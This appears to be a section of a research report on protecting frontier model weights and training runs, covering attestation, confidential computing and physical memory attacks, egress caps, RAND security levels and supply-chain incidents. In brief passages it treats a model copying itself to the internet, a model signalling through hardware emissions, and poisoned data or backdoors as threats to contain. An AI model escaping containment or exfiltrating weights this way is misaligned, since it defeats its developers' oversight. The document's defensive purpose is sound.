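3. The TPM combines each new measurement *m* with the value *R* it already holds, using the rule *R*<sub>new</sub> = hash(*R*<sub>old</sub>, *m*). Software can add to this record but can't erase or reorder it, so a malicious program that has already run can't remove its own trace.
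4. A separate machine, the verifier, sends the node a fresh random number.
5. The TPM signs the record and the random number with a private key that never leaves the chip. Including the random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old report.
6. The verifier checks the signature, checks the manufacturer's certificate for the key, and compares the record with the values it expects. If everything matches, it can let the node join the cluster or send it a decryption key.

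Secure Boot prevents unapproved software from running, while measured boot lets it run but records it. Attestation sends that record to another party in a signed report.

Accelerators and protected virtual machines produce their own reports, so a complete check on a GPU server involves several signers.

| Report | What it covers | Whose certificate supports the signature |
|---|---|---|
| TPM report | Start-up firmware, boot programs and kernel | The TPM's manufacturer |
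| Intel TDX quote | The protected virtual machine as it was at launch | Intel |
| GPU report | The GPU's boot code, firmware and protection mode | Nvidia |

The choice of verifier matters as much as the signatures. If a cloud provider checks the reports and tells the customer only that they passed, the customer still has to trust the provider. To avoid this, the customer needs to run the verifier or choose an independent party to run it.

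The list of expected values also takes work to maintain, because every legitimate firmware update changes the measurements. Upstage's cluster, for example, had 504 GPUs, each with its own firmware. A verifier with an outdated list would reject healthy nodes, and an operator who wants the training run to continue may be tempted to ignore the warnings.

### What a valid report leaves open

A valid attestation report shows that a genuine chip measured certain software when the machine or virtual machine started. That software may still contain flaws. A node running a vulnerable version of MUNGE, the service that Slurm uses to authenticate jobs, would pass if the verifier's list of approved software included that version. An attacker who exploited the flaw after start-up would not change the start-up record. Unmeasured components can also be malicious without affecting the result.

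The report also does not show where the machine is or who has been near it. *PAL\*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting properties of large generative models, relies on these reports from Intel processors and Nvidia H100 GPUs, and assumes that nobody has tapped the memory connections or physically swapped a GPU.

Attestation can be trusted only if the signing key stays secret. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) demonstrated how to extract, using software alone, the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. The attack ran code on the security processor inside the chip, then exploited weak access rules on the component that stores the secret. Because AMD's keys depend only on this secret and the firmware version, someone who knows the secret can sign a report that falsely shows the machine running current, patched firmware. A verifier therefore can't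 protect itself just by requiring the latest firmware. Milan dates from 2021, and the demonstration doesn't show that newer AMD processors have the same weakness.

### Confidential computing on several GPUs

Attestation shows a customer what is running, and confidential computing is meant to keep the operator from reading it by running it in a protected area called a trusted execution environment (TEE). On current Intel servers, the TDX feature encrypts a virtual machine's main memory with keys that the host system never has. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs can join the TEE. The processor and GPU then encrypt the data and commands that pass between them, and GPUs in the same server encrypt their NVLink traffic.

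Model weights are probably stored unencrypted in GPU memory. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) reports that the GPU controls who may read its memory but doesn't encrypt the weights there, because decrypting them on every access would be too slow. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the weights as encrypted in GPU memory too, but its list of what is encrypted includes only the links and command channel, not the memory itself. The difference matters only if an attacker can bypass the GPU's access controls, for example by altering its firmware or attaching probes.

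The protection becomes harder to maintain when a job spans many servers. Nvidia's protected area ends at the edge of the NVLink network, which covers 72 GPUs in the company's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72. Jain and colleagues note that it does not encrypt InfiniBand and Ethernet traffic between racks, and that a single unprotected node breaks the guarantee for the whole job. A developer could encrypt the traffic in software, but would then have to encrypt and decrypt the gradients from every training step. Asad and Grunseid describe transfer between servers as structurally harder under confidential computing, but did not measure it.

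Checkpoints can be copied off a protected GPU quickly. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second between a protected B200 and its host, so copying all 183 GB of usable GPU memory would take less than 20 seconds. But the copy then leaves the protected area and needs separate encryption before it reaches storage.

### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid ran the same work with protection on and off, on the same server with eight B200 GPUs. Jain and colleagues cite older studies, at least one of which used the earlier H100.

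| Work | Hardware | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Serving a model on one GPU, with tuned software | B200 | Under 1% |
| Serving a model on one GPU, with software as shipped | B200 | 35–39% |
| Serving a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | B200 | About 1.5% |
| Serving the same model on eight GPUs | B200 | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | B200 | 10–13% |
| Serving, in studies cited by Jain and colleagues | H100 and others | 10–20% more delay |
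| Training across several servers | B200 | Not measured |

The slowdown from confidential computing when serving models varies widely, mostly because of how the software sends instructions to the GPU. With protection on, each instruction from the processor takes about 12 microseconds longer. A simulated step that sent 181 separate instructions took 2.4 times as long, but recording them once and replaying them as a group reduced the slowdown to 4%. An operator who tests badly configured software could wrongly conclude that confidential computing is too slow to use.

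Training is different because the GPUs must constantly exchange gradients. Asad and Grunseid attribute the entire 10–13% slowdown to encrypting that traffic, so grouping instructions won't remove it. They trained two of their own models, with about 41 and 43 billion parameters. The same percentage would add roughly two to three days to the 21.9-day first stage of Beam's training, but Beam's traffic also crossed between racks, so its actual slowdown could differ.

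The measurements come from two employees of Confidential.ai, which develops tools for confidential computing and benefits from low overhead figures. Their paired design is careful, though, and they report that an early, uncontrolled run showed 16% overhead for a workload whose actual overhead was 2%. They measured only the overhead and took the security guarantee as given. They also found that protection disables the usual tools for tracing where a GPU spends its time, which could seriously inconvenience engineers trying to speed up a training run.

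### Reading protected memory with a cheap device

A series of physical tests in 2025 disproved the claim that the operator can't read the data. In the TEE.fail attack, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix placed a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a server's memory module and its slot. The board let them observe encrypted data moving to and from the processor. CyberInsider reported that they built the equipment for under $1,000, partly from second-hand components.

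The attack exploits a shortcut in the encryption. Intel and AMD server processors compute the encrypted value from the key, the memory address and the data, so the same data at the same address always looks the same:

*C* = *E*<sub>key</sub>(address, data)

An observer of encrypted memory can't read a value but can see when it changes and when an earlier value returns. If a program's secret key determines which values it writes, those patterns can reveal the key piece by piece. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that an earlier Intel design for consumer machines resisted such attacks by changing the encryption on every write. Restoring that protection would require new hardware inside the processor.

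Battering RAM, another attack from 2025, uses its interposer to make several addresses lead to the same memory location, so the attacker can reach protected data through an unprotected address. Processors can check for duplicate addresses at startup, but *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* notes that Battering RAM evades this check. Battering RAM worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail also works on DDR5 and therefore on the latest Intel and AMD protections, according to SecurityWeek. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) lists both attacks as papers at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading peer-reviewed conference.

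*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the TEE.fail attack takes three minutes and that, in addition to the board, it requires control of the operating system's kernel. These conditions would be hard for an outsider to meet, but a dishonest operator already meets them because it runs the host system and its technicians can open the servers.

The operator also does not have to attack the machine that holds the weights, because TEE.fail can extract the keys that sign attestation reports. An operator could take a key from one server, use it to sign a false report for another, and wait for the customer to send the decryption key for its model. Nvidia's GPU protection relies on the processor's protected virtual machine, so TEE.fail could also make GPU work pass attestation while it ran unprotected. The interposer does not need to tap the GPU's own memory, which is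 packaged with the chip and has no slot.

SC Media reported that Intel and AMD both published advisories but that neither plans a fix. Both companies regard physical attacks of this kind as outside the scope of their products' protections. This position is consistent, but it is hard to reconcile with how people describe the technology. Guo and Tomlinson, for example, write that confidential computing keeps data isolated even from the operators of AI data centres.

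*TEE Anchor* (September 2026) argues that machines in tightly guarded data centres resist these attacks better, and proposes that organisations endorse their own machines so that a verifier can tell where a report comes from. This helps a customer who trusts the provider as a company but worries about thieves or remote intruders. It offers little to a customer who distrusts the provider, since the provider employs the guards. Confidential computing still makes theft harder for an administrator who works remotely or cannot open a server. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth among priorities for AI security and ranked a purpose-built, tamper-resistant module for model weights eighth.

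### Hardware that arrives already altered

A supplier, shipper or repairer can tamper with a server before its owner switches it on. Guo and Tomlinson warn that states target servers, accelerators and network equipment to install backdoors or prepare sabotage, and that the rush for AI hardware has left the supply chain concentrated and poorly secured. They give no count of confirmed cases.

A server's baseboard management controller (BMC) requests identifying information from the power supply, network card and GPU boards, and Moore found that it accepts the responses without checking a signature. Even a minor component, if counterfeit or second-hand, could send a malformed response that exploits a flaw in the BMC. Shared suppliers add to the risk. Many brands of server run AMI's BMC firmware, and its source code leaked in 2021 after a ransomware attack, which made it easier for anyone who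 obtained the code to look for flaws.

Inspection works best on visible or measurable changes. Technicians can compare a board with a known good one, by eye or by X-ray, and have a fair chance of noticing an added chip or an interposer left in a memory slot. They can also use an external device to read the firmware directly from its flash chip and compare it with the manufacturer's copy, so they don't have to rely on a possibly compromised controller. A change inside a processor is much harder to find, because confirming the circuit may require destroying the chip. Attestation doesn't solve this, since a chip altered in the manufacturer's own factory would still produce reports signed with the manufacturer's key. Seals and cameras also matter, because an interposer removed after a few minutes leaves no visible trace.

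Inspecting a random sample of servers can catch widespread tampering but will probably miss changes to a few selected machines. Suppose a buyer inspects 100 of 10,000 servers and the inspection detects every alteration in those it examines. The chance of finding at least one altered server is about 63% if 1% of the 10,000 are altered, but only about 5% if five are. A buyer with a small cluster, such as Upstage's 63 nodes, could inspect every server.

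### CloakLM and its limits

CloakLM is a lower-overhead way to protect a model on hardware its owner doesn't control. The software scatters the model's weights in GPU memory, so anyone who copies the memory gets pieces in an unknown order. Ordinary software loads a model's layers in sequence and stores them in long continuous blocks. Jain and colleagues used that regularity to reconstruct 11 GB of a Llama model from a memory copy in about eight hours.

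CloakLM loads the layers in random order and then spreads their contents over random 2 MB pages. In the tests, the share of address ranges stored contiguously fell from over 90% to below 3%. The same attack then did not succeed within eight hours, even on a 64 MB model. Such a model fills 32 pages, and an attacker who knows nothing about their order would face about 2.6 × 10<sup>35</sup> possible arrangements.

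The software also floods the connection between processor and GPU with harmless traffic, which increased the time needed to copy out 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. That delay alone would do little to stop a thief. The extra traffic did not measurably slow the model once it was running, but it added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte.

These results cover a narrow set of attacks. Jain and colleagues used L40S GPUs, not the larger chips common in training clusters, and they simulated the device that intercepts data on the connection instead of building one. Their reconstruction attack tried different page orders, but a better one might use patterns in the weights to guess which pages belong together. CloakLM also assumes a trusted host system, because anyone who controls the host can read the map of page locations. It therefore offers no protection from an operator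 who administers the host, the main threat that confidential computing addresses. Jain and colleagues present CloakLM and confidential computing as complementary, and they aim to make theft harder rather than impossible.

They leave training for future work. Weights change constantly during training, so a copy soon goes out of date, and developers usually train on a few uniform clusters that they control closely. A deployed model keeps the same weights in memory for long periods, often on several kinds of rented machines.

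These are good reasons to begin with inference, but training copies still have value. A copy made near the end of a run may be almost as capable as the finished model. Training can also include a lot of inference, as Beam's reinforcement learning did. Page scattering might work on the inference servers, since each update could overwrite the old weights in the same scattered pages, but Jain and colleagues didn't test it there.

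## Keeping model weights inside the cluster

Sound firmware and encrypted memory make it harder for an intruder to read a model's weights. A developer also has to plan for intruders who succeed anyway, and for theft by engineers whose jobs require reading the weights. Either kind of thief still has to get a usable copy out of the cluster, and the weights are so large that the developer has a chance to stop the transfer.

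The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats the data centres that train frontier models as a distinct class of infrastructure because of the value concentrated in them. It identifies highly capable states and sophisticated insiders as likely thieves.

### What makes weights an unusual secret

A developer can't revoke a stolen model the way a user can change a stolen password. A thief with suitable hardware can keep running the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. Running a model is also cheap compared with training it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). The thief would also need the model's architecture, the plan of its layers, but RAND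 thinks the thief might infer it from the weights.

Encryption protects weights less well than it protects most secrets. A hardware security module can keep a signing key inside it because signing takes so little computing that the module can do it itself. A model uses its weights in every calculation, so the accelerators need them decrypted for as long as the model runs.

The weights also have to be in many places at once. A model with one trillion parameters takes up 2 TB at two bytes per parameter, more than ten B200 GPUs can hold, so every working copy occupies at least two eight-GPU nodes. According to VentureBeat, the NVLink connections in Nvidia's Rubin NVL72 rack carry 260 TB per second in total, enough in principle to move the whole model in about eight milliseconds. Training depends on that speed, so an operator can slow a thief down only where data leaves the cluster.

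### Where the copies are

A developer routinely makes many copies of a model's weights, and a thief, who needs only one, will look for the copy with the weakest protection.

| Stage | Where the weights are | What makes these copies hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Training | GPU memory, checkpoints, backups | Old checkpoints accumulate |
| Reinforcement learning | Inference servers that produce the model's attempts | They may outnumber the training machines |
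| Research | Servers for testing, fine-tuning and studying the model | Researchers make copies as they need them |
| Conversion | Compact versions that are cheaper to run | They are smaller, so they are quicker to steal |
| Release | Inference data centres, clouds, customers' machines, outside testers | Other organisations may control the machines |

Checkpoints make up most of the volume. Upstage saved 523 checkpoints in 55 days. If the developer of a trillion-parameter model saved as many and kept them all, the weights alone would fill about 1,000 TB, though only the later checkpoints would be worth much to a thief.

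Copies of the weights made for research are the easiest to lose track of. Thiergart expected developers to move weights off researchers' laptops and keep them only in data centres, but a researcher can also leave a copy on a forgotten server. RAND's SL2 benchmark therefore requires a company either to block unapproved copies or to regularly search its network for them.

### How long it takes to send a model

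The time needed to send a model out of a cluster is

*t* = 8*NB* / *R*

where *N* is the number of parameters, *B* the bytes per parameter and *R* the speed of the connection in bits per second. One trillion parameters at two bytes each come to 16 trillion bits. At 100 gigabits per second, they take 160 seconds to send. At one megabit per second, they take about 185 days.

A thief can shrink the weights before sending them out. Ordinary compression may not save much, but rounding each number from 16 bits to four cuts the file to a quarter of its size, and RAND notes that four-bit models still perform decently. Many large models also use a mixture of experts, a design in which only some parts work on each token. RAND warns that stealing even a quarter of such a model might give a thief dangerous capabilities.

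| Speed of the connection | Full copy, 2 TB | Four-bit copy, 500 GB | A quarter of the four-bit copy, 125 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 160 seconds | 40 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 67 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days | 12 days |
| 25 kilobits per second | 20 years | 5 years | 15 months |

RAND advises developers to assume that a model's effective size is no more than a tenth of its actual size. Under that assumption, capping outbound traffic at one megabit per second delays a thief by about 19 days instead of 185. The thief would first have to convert the model to a compact version inside the cluster, which gives defenders another chance to detect the theft. But if the developer has already made a compact version, as Reflection did for Beam, the thief can take that.

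Legitimate traffic also limits how low the cap can go. A hypothetical service that sends its users a million tokens per second, at about four bytes each, needs 32 megabits per second. With a cap of 40 megabits per second, a thief who uses only the spare 8 needs 23 days to take the full copy and about six to take the four-bit one. If he can send pieces of the model in place of users' answers, the full copy takes less than five days and the four-bit one just over a day. Users would presumably complain about the missing answers.

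A training cluster needs to send out less data than a busy inference service does. Its engineers need logs and progress figures, which take up little space, so the operator can set a much lower cap on outbound data.

A cap that delays a patient state by six months helps only if someone notices the theft before it is complete. A delay of several years is more useful because the stolen model may be out of date by the time the last piece arrives.

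### RAND's central measures

RAND's benchmarks contain dozens of safeguards. Four groups of them bear most directly on copying the weights, and they stop different attackers.

At SL2, weights stay on servers. At SL3, they stay in a few centrally managed places, and making another full copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive. Limiting copies mainly stops opportunistic hackers (OC2) who would otherwise find a neglected one. It also reduces the number of insiders who could steal a copy, but it does not protect against an attacker who can get into the main store.

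RAND also suggests limiting how many people have each kind of access at SL3. For example, no more than 20 should be able to make full copies. The experts it consulted disagreed sharply about such limits. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others considered a cut that deep unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

**Hardened interfaces.** At SL3, even authorised researchers can no longer open the file that holds the weights. They work with the model through software that makes copying difficult. This is mainly a defence against insiders, and against criminals who have taken over an insider's account (both OC3). RAND offers three designs:

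- A reviewed program accepts only certain requests. For example, it takes in text and returns the model's answer.
- Researchers run any code they like on a protected server, but only a small amount of data can come out.
- Researchers work freely in a closed room with no outside network connection, and guards make sure that no storage device enters or leaves.

The first design is hard to get right. If a function returns even a single weight, an engineer can call it a trillion times to collect a trillion weights. Training code causes a similar problem because researchers often choose their own loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors. A dishonest researcher could write one whose score reveals a weight. RAND notes that much popular software for debugging and for studying models' internals fits none of the three designs because it gives full access to the weights.

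RAND requires encrypted storage from SL1 and a dedicated system for managing the keys from SL2. Encryption protects the weights from a thief who takes a disk, taps an outside connection or gets into the storage system without the keys, but not from an attacker with root access to a node where the model is running. RAND therefore adds confidential computing at SL4, which must resist physical attacks. The GPU versions available in 2024 did not meet that requirement.

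**Egress limits** cap how much data can leave the cluster and are aimed at attackers who have already reached the weights. For a 2 TB model, RAND's examples for each level give the following results.

| Level | What the limit covers | Example limit | For a 2 TB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Servers where researchers run their own code | 1% of the weights per year | 20 GB per year |
| SL4 | All network connections out of the protected area, capped by hardware | 5% of the weights per year | 100 GB per year, or about 25 kilobits per second |
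| SL5 | Everything that leaves the isolated network, including disks and paper | 50 GB per month | 600 GB per year |

SL4 is a large step because hardware enforces the limit, for instance through cables that can't carry more data. An attacker with root access could turn off a software limit but would have to visit the building to change a cable, so the measure is effective against state hackers who work remotely (OC4). The operator must also limit the management network, the backup system and the data transfer nodes, because an attacker could otherwise use those connections to get around the cap.

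The SL5 figure allows more data out than the SL4 cap does for a model of this size. Ten months' allowance would be enough for a four-bit copy. RAND relies instead on disks that each hold no more than a hundredth of the model, and on several people reviewing and approving everything that leaves, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well they review.

RAND's SL3 example has a similar problem. It suggests a limit of 1 GB per month for each approved researcher and no more than 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need about 42 years to remove a four-bit copy, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need ten months. The accounts' combined allowance of 600 GB per year is also far above the 1% that RAND gives as the total.

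The experts argued heatedly about egress limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The two sides may have had different clusters in mind, since a cap that hardly affects training could severely disrupt a public service. Egress limits also don't stop distillation, in which someone trains an imitation on the model's ordinary answers. To counter distillation, RAND suggests limiting how fast each account can query the model and looking for unusual patterns of questions.

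At SL4, RAND also recommends that developers test the barrier by running, inside the protected area, software that keeps trying to copy itself to the internet. This is a good way to check whether a cap shown in the network diagram is enforced.

### What developers say they have adopted

Anthropic's May 2025 announcement gave the most detail. It described more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and a list of approved programs for the company's computers. Anthropic also said it had introduced preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth where the weights are kept, and hoped eventually to make them low enough that a thief would struggle to finish copying the weights before anyone noticed. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 listed access control, hardened infrastructure, egress controls and monitoring as its protections for weights.

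These statements show that at least two leading developers consider some form of egress control practical. They are weak evidence of how much protection the companies have, because neither said how low its limits were, and a cap of one gigabit per second would be almost worthless.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic have also set out how confidential computing could protect inference. They distinguish keeping the model secret from keeping users' data secret. Their paper describes a design, so it doesn't establish that Anthropic protects its own weights this way.

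### A standard for SL5

RAND's SL5 benchmark is a list of measures, some of which did not exist in 2024. A more detailed, voluntary standard for SL5, developed outside government, followed in May 2026. Its first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as changes to buildings and chips, so that developers could still reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It adapts 43 controls from NIST's general catalogue, counting enhancements separately.

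The design has three layers:

1. The outer layer is the Red Zone, a physically hardened space built to the rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms that hold secret information. It has no windows unless safety codes demand them, and no wireless devices. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times.
2. The SL5 Network operates inside the Red Zone and has no connection to any outside network. Staff develop, train and use the protected models there.
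3. Weight Enclaves are smaller networks within the SL5 Network. They hold the weights and every system that needs direct access to them, including those for training, inference and fine-tuning.

Each enclave has a narrow, controlled connection to the surrounding SL5 Network, through which code can enter and results can leave. The standard still calls the enclaves air-gapped, a term that usually means having no network connection. Hardware caps the outgoing data. The standard leaves each organisation to set the cap according to the size of its models and the threat it expects, and lists the right threshold as an open question.

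To stay under the cap, the developer can do more of the work inside the enclave. It can delete a model's long chains of reasoning and send out only the answers, or send a short plan for an experiment and let a weaker model outside carry it out. The approach fails if the useful output is nearly as large as the model, and the standard says other controls would then be necessary.

Only tested and signed code may run inside an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Researchers can still try out unreviewed code elsewhere on the SL5 Network, on machines with few privileges and no weights. But an engineer investigating a fault in a training run would have to test and sign every diagnostic program before running it in the enclave.

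New data also has to pass through a separate staging area, where software scans it for poisoned training data and other hostile content. According to the standard, the best methods available can't reliably detect such content from a sophisticated attacker.

Some requirements depend on suppliers. The accelerators must encrypt the data they exchange, run only signed code and prevent the host computer from reading their memory. Chip makers have to design these features in before finalising a chip, so a developer can't add them later. Racks in the enclaves also need shielding that reduces radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, partly in case a model learns to send signals by varying its hardware's emissions.

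The ban on outside connections would be hardest on a company that sells access to its models, because customers couldn't reach a protected model over the internet. The standard therefore fits internal research and some government work much better than a public service.

### Training at more than one site

Each Weight Enclave must occupy a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Any transfer that exceeds the limit on outgoing data must travel on encrypted disks under guard. These restrictions rule out the usual way of training one model at several distant sites.

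In ordinary training split across sites, the sites must combine their gradients after every step. For a trillion-parameter model, the gradients take up about 2 TB at two bytes each. If a step took ten seconds, two sites would need a connection of 1.6 terabits per second in each direction, more than a million times what a cap of one megabit per second allows.

Some training methods let each site train alone for hundreds of steps and then exchange only the accumulated changes. With an exchange every 500 steps and four bits per number, the same model would need about 800 megabits per second, which is far less but still 800 times the cap. The exchange is also a security risk, because anyone who has an old checkpoint and the later changes can work out the current weights.

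Disks could carry the data. A van that delivers 2 TB in six hours averages about 740 megabits per second, which is close to what the exchange needs. The delay is a problem, because at ten seconds per step each site would complete 2,160 steps during one trip, and the two versions of the model would diverge. Each trip would also carry a nearly complete copy of the weights by road.

A developer would therefore probably have to train at one site with enough electricity and space. Neighbouring buildings may be acceptable, since the standard allows encrypted connections between buildings if they run through hardened, alarmed conduit. That would suit the clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs that already spread one network over adjacent buildings, but it would not help a developer whose power supply is split between distant regions. The standard lists distributed training as a key open question.

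### A data centre for finished models

Protecting a finished model is easier than protecting one during training. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, proposes a purpose-built SL5 facility that runs trained models but doesn't train them. RAND says developers could build one today with proven technology. Two years earlier, it had said nobody could yet achieve SL5, but the new design covers a much narrower task, so the two claims are compatible. RAND is still calling for detailed designs and prototypes, so the proposed facility hasn't been tested against a real attack.

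The design divides the facility into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, devices that physically allow data to travel in only one direction. For example, a diode can be an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a detector at the other. A diode leading into the facility can carry requests, but a thief can't use the same link to send anything out. Answers must leave through another link, which needs its own limit because a diode controls only the direction of the data.

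RAND also wants formal verification for the most important components, including the rules for exchanging data between separate parts. Engineers specify exactly what a component must do and then prove mathematically that its design always does it. Such proofs become very difficult for large programs, which is one reason the facility would have as few features as possible. Engineers also can't use a proof to find out whether they specified the wrong requirement.

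RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the facility unsuitable for general use. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Training could tolerate only some of these restrictions.

| Simplification | When running a finished model | When training a new one |
|---|---|---|
| Limited connectivity | Slows or prevents public use | Tolerable if the data arrives beforehand |
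| Fixed software | Possible for long periods | Engineers need to change code and settings |
| Unchanging weights | Operators load them once | Every step changes them, and checkpoints save them |
| Small outputs | Answers are short | The finished model eventually has to leave |
| Restricted physical access | Other machines can take over from a failed one | One failed node can stop the whole run |

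Fixed software is the least practical of these restrictions for training. Upstage's engineers had to reorganise their files, retune their storage and work around faults in new software before their cluster ran well. In 2024, RAND also doubted that popular machine-learning software would pass a strict security review, because it depends on so many other packages. Engineers could formally verify the connection between a training cluster and the outside world, but not all the software running inside the cluster.

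Moving the finished model is a smaller problem because it happens rarely. Several people can approve each transfer on an encrypted disk. RAND's 2024 benchmark proposed a more ambitious safeguard, a tamper-proof device that holds the weights and runs the model but can't output the weights. RAND knew of no such device. It also didn't resolve how accelerators would share changing weights during training, or how to stop someone from extracting the weights through gradients. It therefore expected developers to train on an isolated network and move the model into these devices for release.

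Nevo also wants to start with small pilot facilities that support inference but not the initial training. He suggests that they could serve as emergency shelters for models that turn out to be dangerous after training. But a secure inference centre protects only the copies inside it, so moving a model there wouldn't recover weights that a state had already taken from an ordinary training cluster.

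### Would SL5 slow research too much?

Researchers make progress by trying things quickly, and many SL5 measures would slow them down. Researchers would have to wait for code reviews, work in guarded rooms without their phones and do without convenient software. RAND acknowledges that the higher security levels require serious compromises on productivity, and its experts disagreed most about the measures that would do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and culture.

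Nevo proposes developing the tools without necessarily using them right away. The country could then adopt SL5 if a model became important enough to need it, without slowing anyone down before then. This is a good argument for funding the research, but using the tools would still slow companies down when they were competing hardest.

According to the May 2026 standard, most experiments don't need the weights of the most capable model, so researchers could run them outside the enclaves. That would help people who design training methods on small models, but it would help less with studying how a large model works internally, which requires its weights. Nobody appears to have published how much SL5 would slow a frontier developer, so both sides are relying on judgement.

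Nevo also explains why companies may spend too little on security even when the benefits to society exceed the costs. A company that slows down to improve security loses ground to rivals that don't, and it bears only part of the harm if someone steals its model. The objection about speed is therefore stronger against one company acting alone than against a rule that applies to all of them.

### Can anyone stop a leading state?

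Some of the experts RAND consulted doubted that any system could significantly hinder an OC5 operation, while others thought the SL3 benchmark would already stop every attacker. Given this disagreement, no one can guarantee that an SL5 cluster would prevent the theft of its weights.

RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. An attacker with a 50% chance of getting through each layer would get through two layers 25% of the time and eight about 0.4% of the time. This calculation assumes the layers are independent, but a bribed administrator or a compromised supplier could defeat several at once.

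Hardware bandwidth caps have an advantage because they don't depend on recognising the attacker. A state that knew of an undisclosed flaw in every program on the cluster would still need years to send a large model through a 25-kilobit-per-second connection. It would have to find another route, such as smuggling out a disk or recruiting the people who approve transfers. Those methods put its agents at risk of arrest, and it can't easily repeat them against every developer.

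The measures can also be worthwhile without guaranteeing security. Even the most capable states run only a few OC5 operations, so making theft require one would protect most models from most attackers. The objection is stronger against anyone who wants to build an extremely dangerous model on the assumption that SL5 will contain it, because even a small chance of theft might be too high.

### Methods leave with people

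An egress limit that would make 2 TB take years to copy out of the cluster does not stop an engineer from describing a training method in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways an attacker could obtain such methods, including from conference talks and screens visible to outsiders. Their experts thought that even the weakest class of attacker would often succeed by targeting people.

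The methods are valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that acquired methods two years ahead of its own would need an eighth as much computing to reach the same performance.

The rival would still have to pay for that eighth, collect the data and carry out the training, all of which someone with the weights can skip. How much the objection matters therefore depends on the thief. A criminal group that steals a method probably can't afford to use it, so protecting the weights protects nearly everything the group could exploit. A state with its own large clusters could use the method, so securing the weights might only delay it.

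Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think developers can still reduce leaks substantially. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing the work so that few people know every part of an important method. They also point out that protecting methods requires protecting weights, because weights can reveal some of the techniques that produced them.

At the top two levels, compartmentalisation might also require a developer to restrict its researchers' travel and conversations, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect to conflict with productivity more than weight security does. A company can confine its weights to one building, but researchers carry what they know outside it and sometimes leave for a competitor.

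## Protecting the training run from tampering and faults

Unlike theft, tampering changes the developer's own copy of a model, and a faulty chip can do the same. A training run has integrity if its data, code and checkpoints are the ones the developer intended and its chips do the arithmetic correctly.

In October 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with a research team's training jobs and that it had dismissed him in August. Online posts claimed that he had disrupted more than 8,000 GPUs and cost the company tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those figures seriously exaggerated and said its commercial models were unaffected.

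Sabotage like this is hard to recognise because large training runs go wrong all the time without anyone's help.

| Symptom | Possible accident | Possible sabotage | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's error suddenly jumps | A bad batch of data; a defective chip | Doctored records; false gradients | Repeat the step on other machines |
| One node keeps crashing | Failing memory or power supply | Restarts through the management controller | Move the job and see whether the fault follows it |
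| A checkpoint doesn't match its recorded hash | An interrupted write; a disk error | Someone edited the file | Compare it with a second copy and the access log |
| The finished model behaves oddly on rare inputs | Odd training data | A planted backdoor | No reliable one |

If a training step gives a different result when rerun on other machines with the same data and code, the first machine is probably faulty. If the result is the same, the cause is more likely to be in the data or code. Neither result shows whether the problem was deliberate. Replacing or repairing a crashing node may destroy evidence of the cause, so it makes sense to save its logs and a copy of its software first.

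### The PyTorch attack of December 2022

The nightly builds of PyTorch, daily test versions of the training library, depended on a package called torchtriton that PyTorch kept on its own server. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the public index of Python software. The installation program, pip, searched both places and installed the malicious one. This technique, called dependency confusion, let the attacker reach users without breaking into PyTorch's systems.

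The PyTorch team warned anyone who had installed a nightly build on Linux with pip between 25 and 30 December. The stable releases were safe. The malicious program collected the machine's name, user account list and environment variables, which often contain passwords and access keys. It also took the user's SSH keys and up to 1,000 small files from the home directory. It sent the data out disguised as DNS queries, the lookups that turn website names into addresses. Many firewalls allow these queries.

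The program skipped files of about 100 kilobytes or more, so it couldn't have taken a large model's weights directly. The SSH keys were more dangerous, because a thief could use them to log in to a cluster as an engineer. The program ran only when someone's code loaded the Triton package, which PyTorch did not do by default, so not everyone who installed the package lost data. PyTorch renamed the dependency and registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI.

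### Attacks on AI packages since then

Attackers have broken into the software that projects use to build and publish packages. In December 2024, attackers compromised the automated build process of Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition package, and put a cryptocurrency miner into its releases.

In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that lets programs use many companies' language models through one interface. The malicious code searched for SSH keys, cloud credentials and Kubernetes secrets. In one version, it ran whenever Python started, even if the program never used LiteLLM. The attackers had earlier compromised Trivy, a security scanner in LiteLLM's build process, and used it to obtain the project's publishing credentials.

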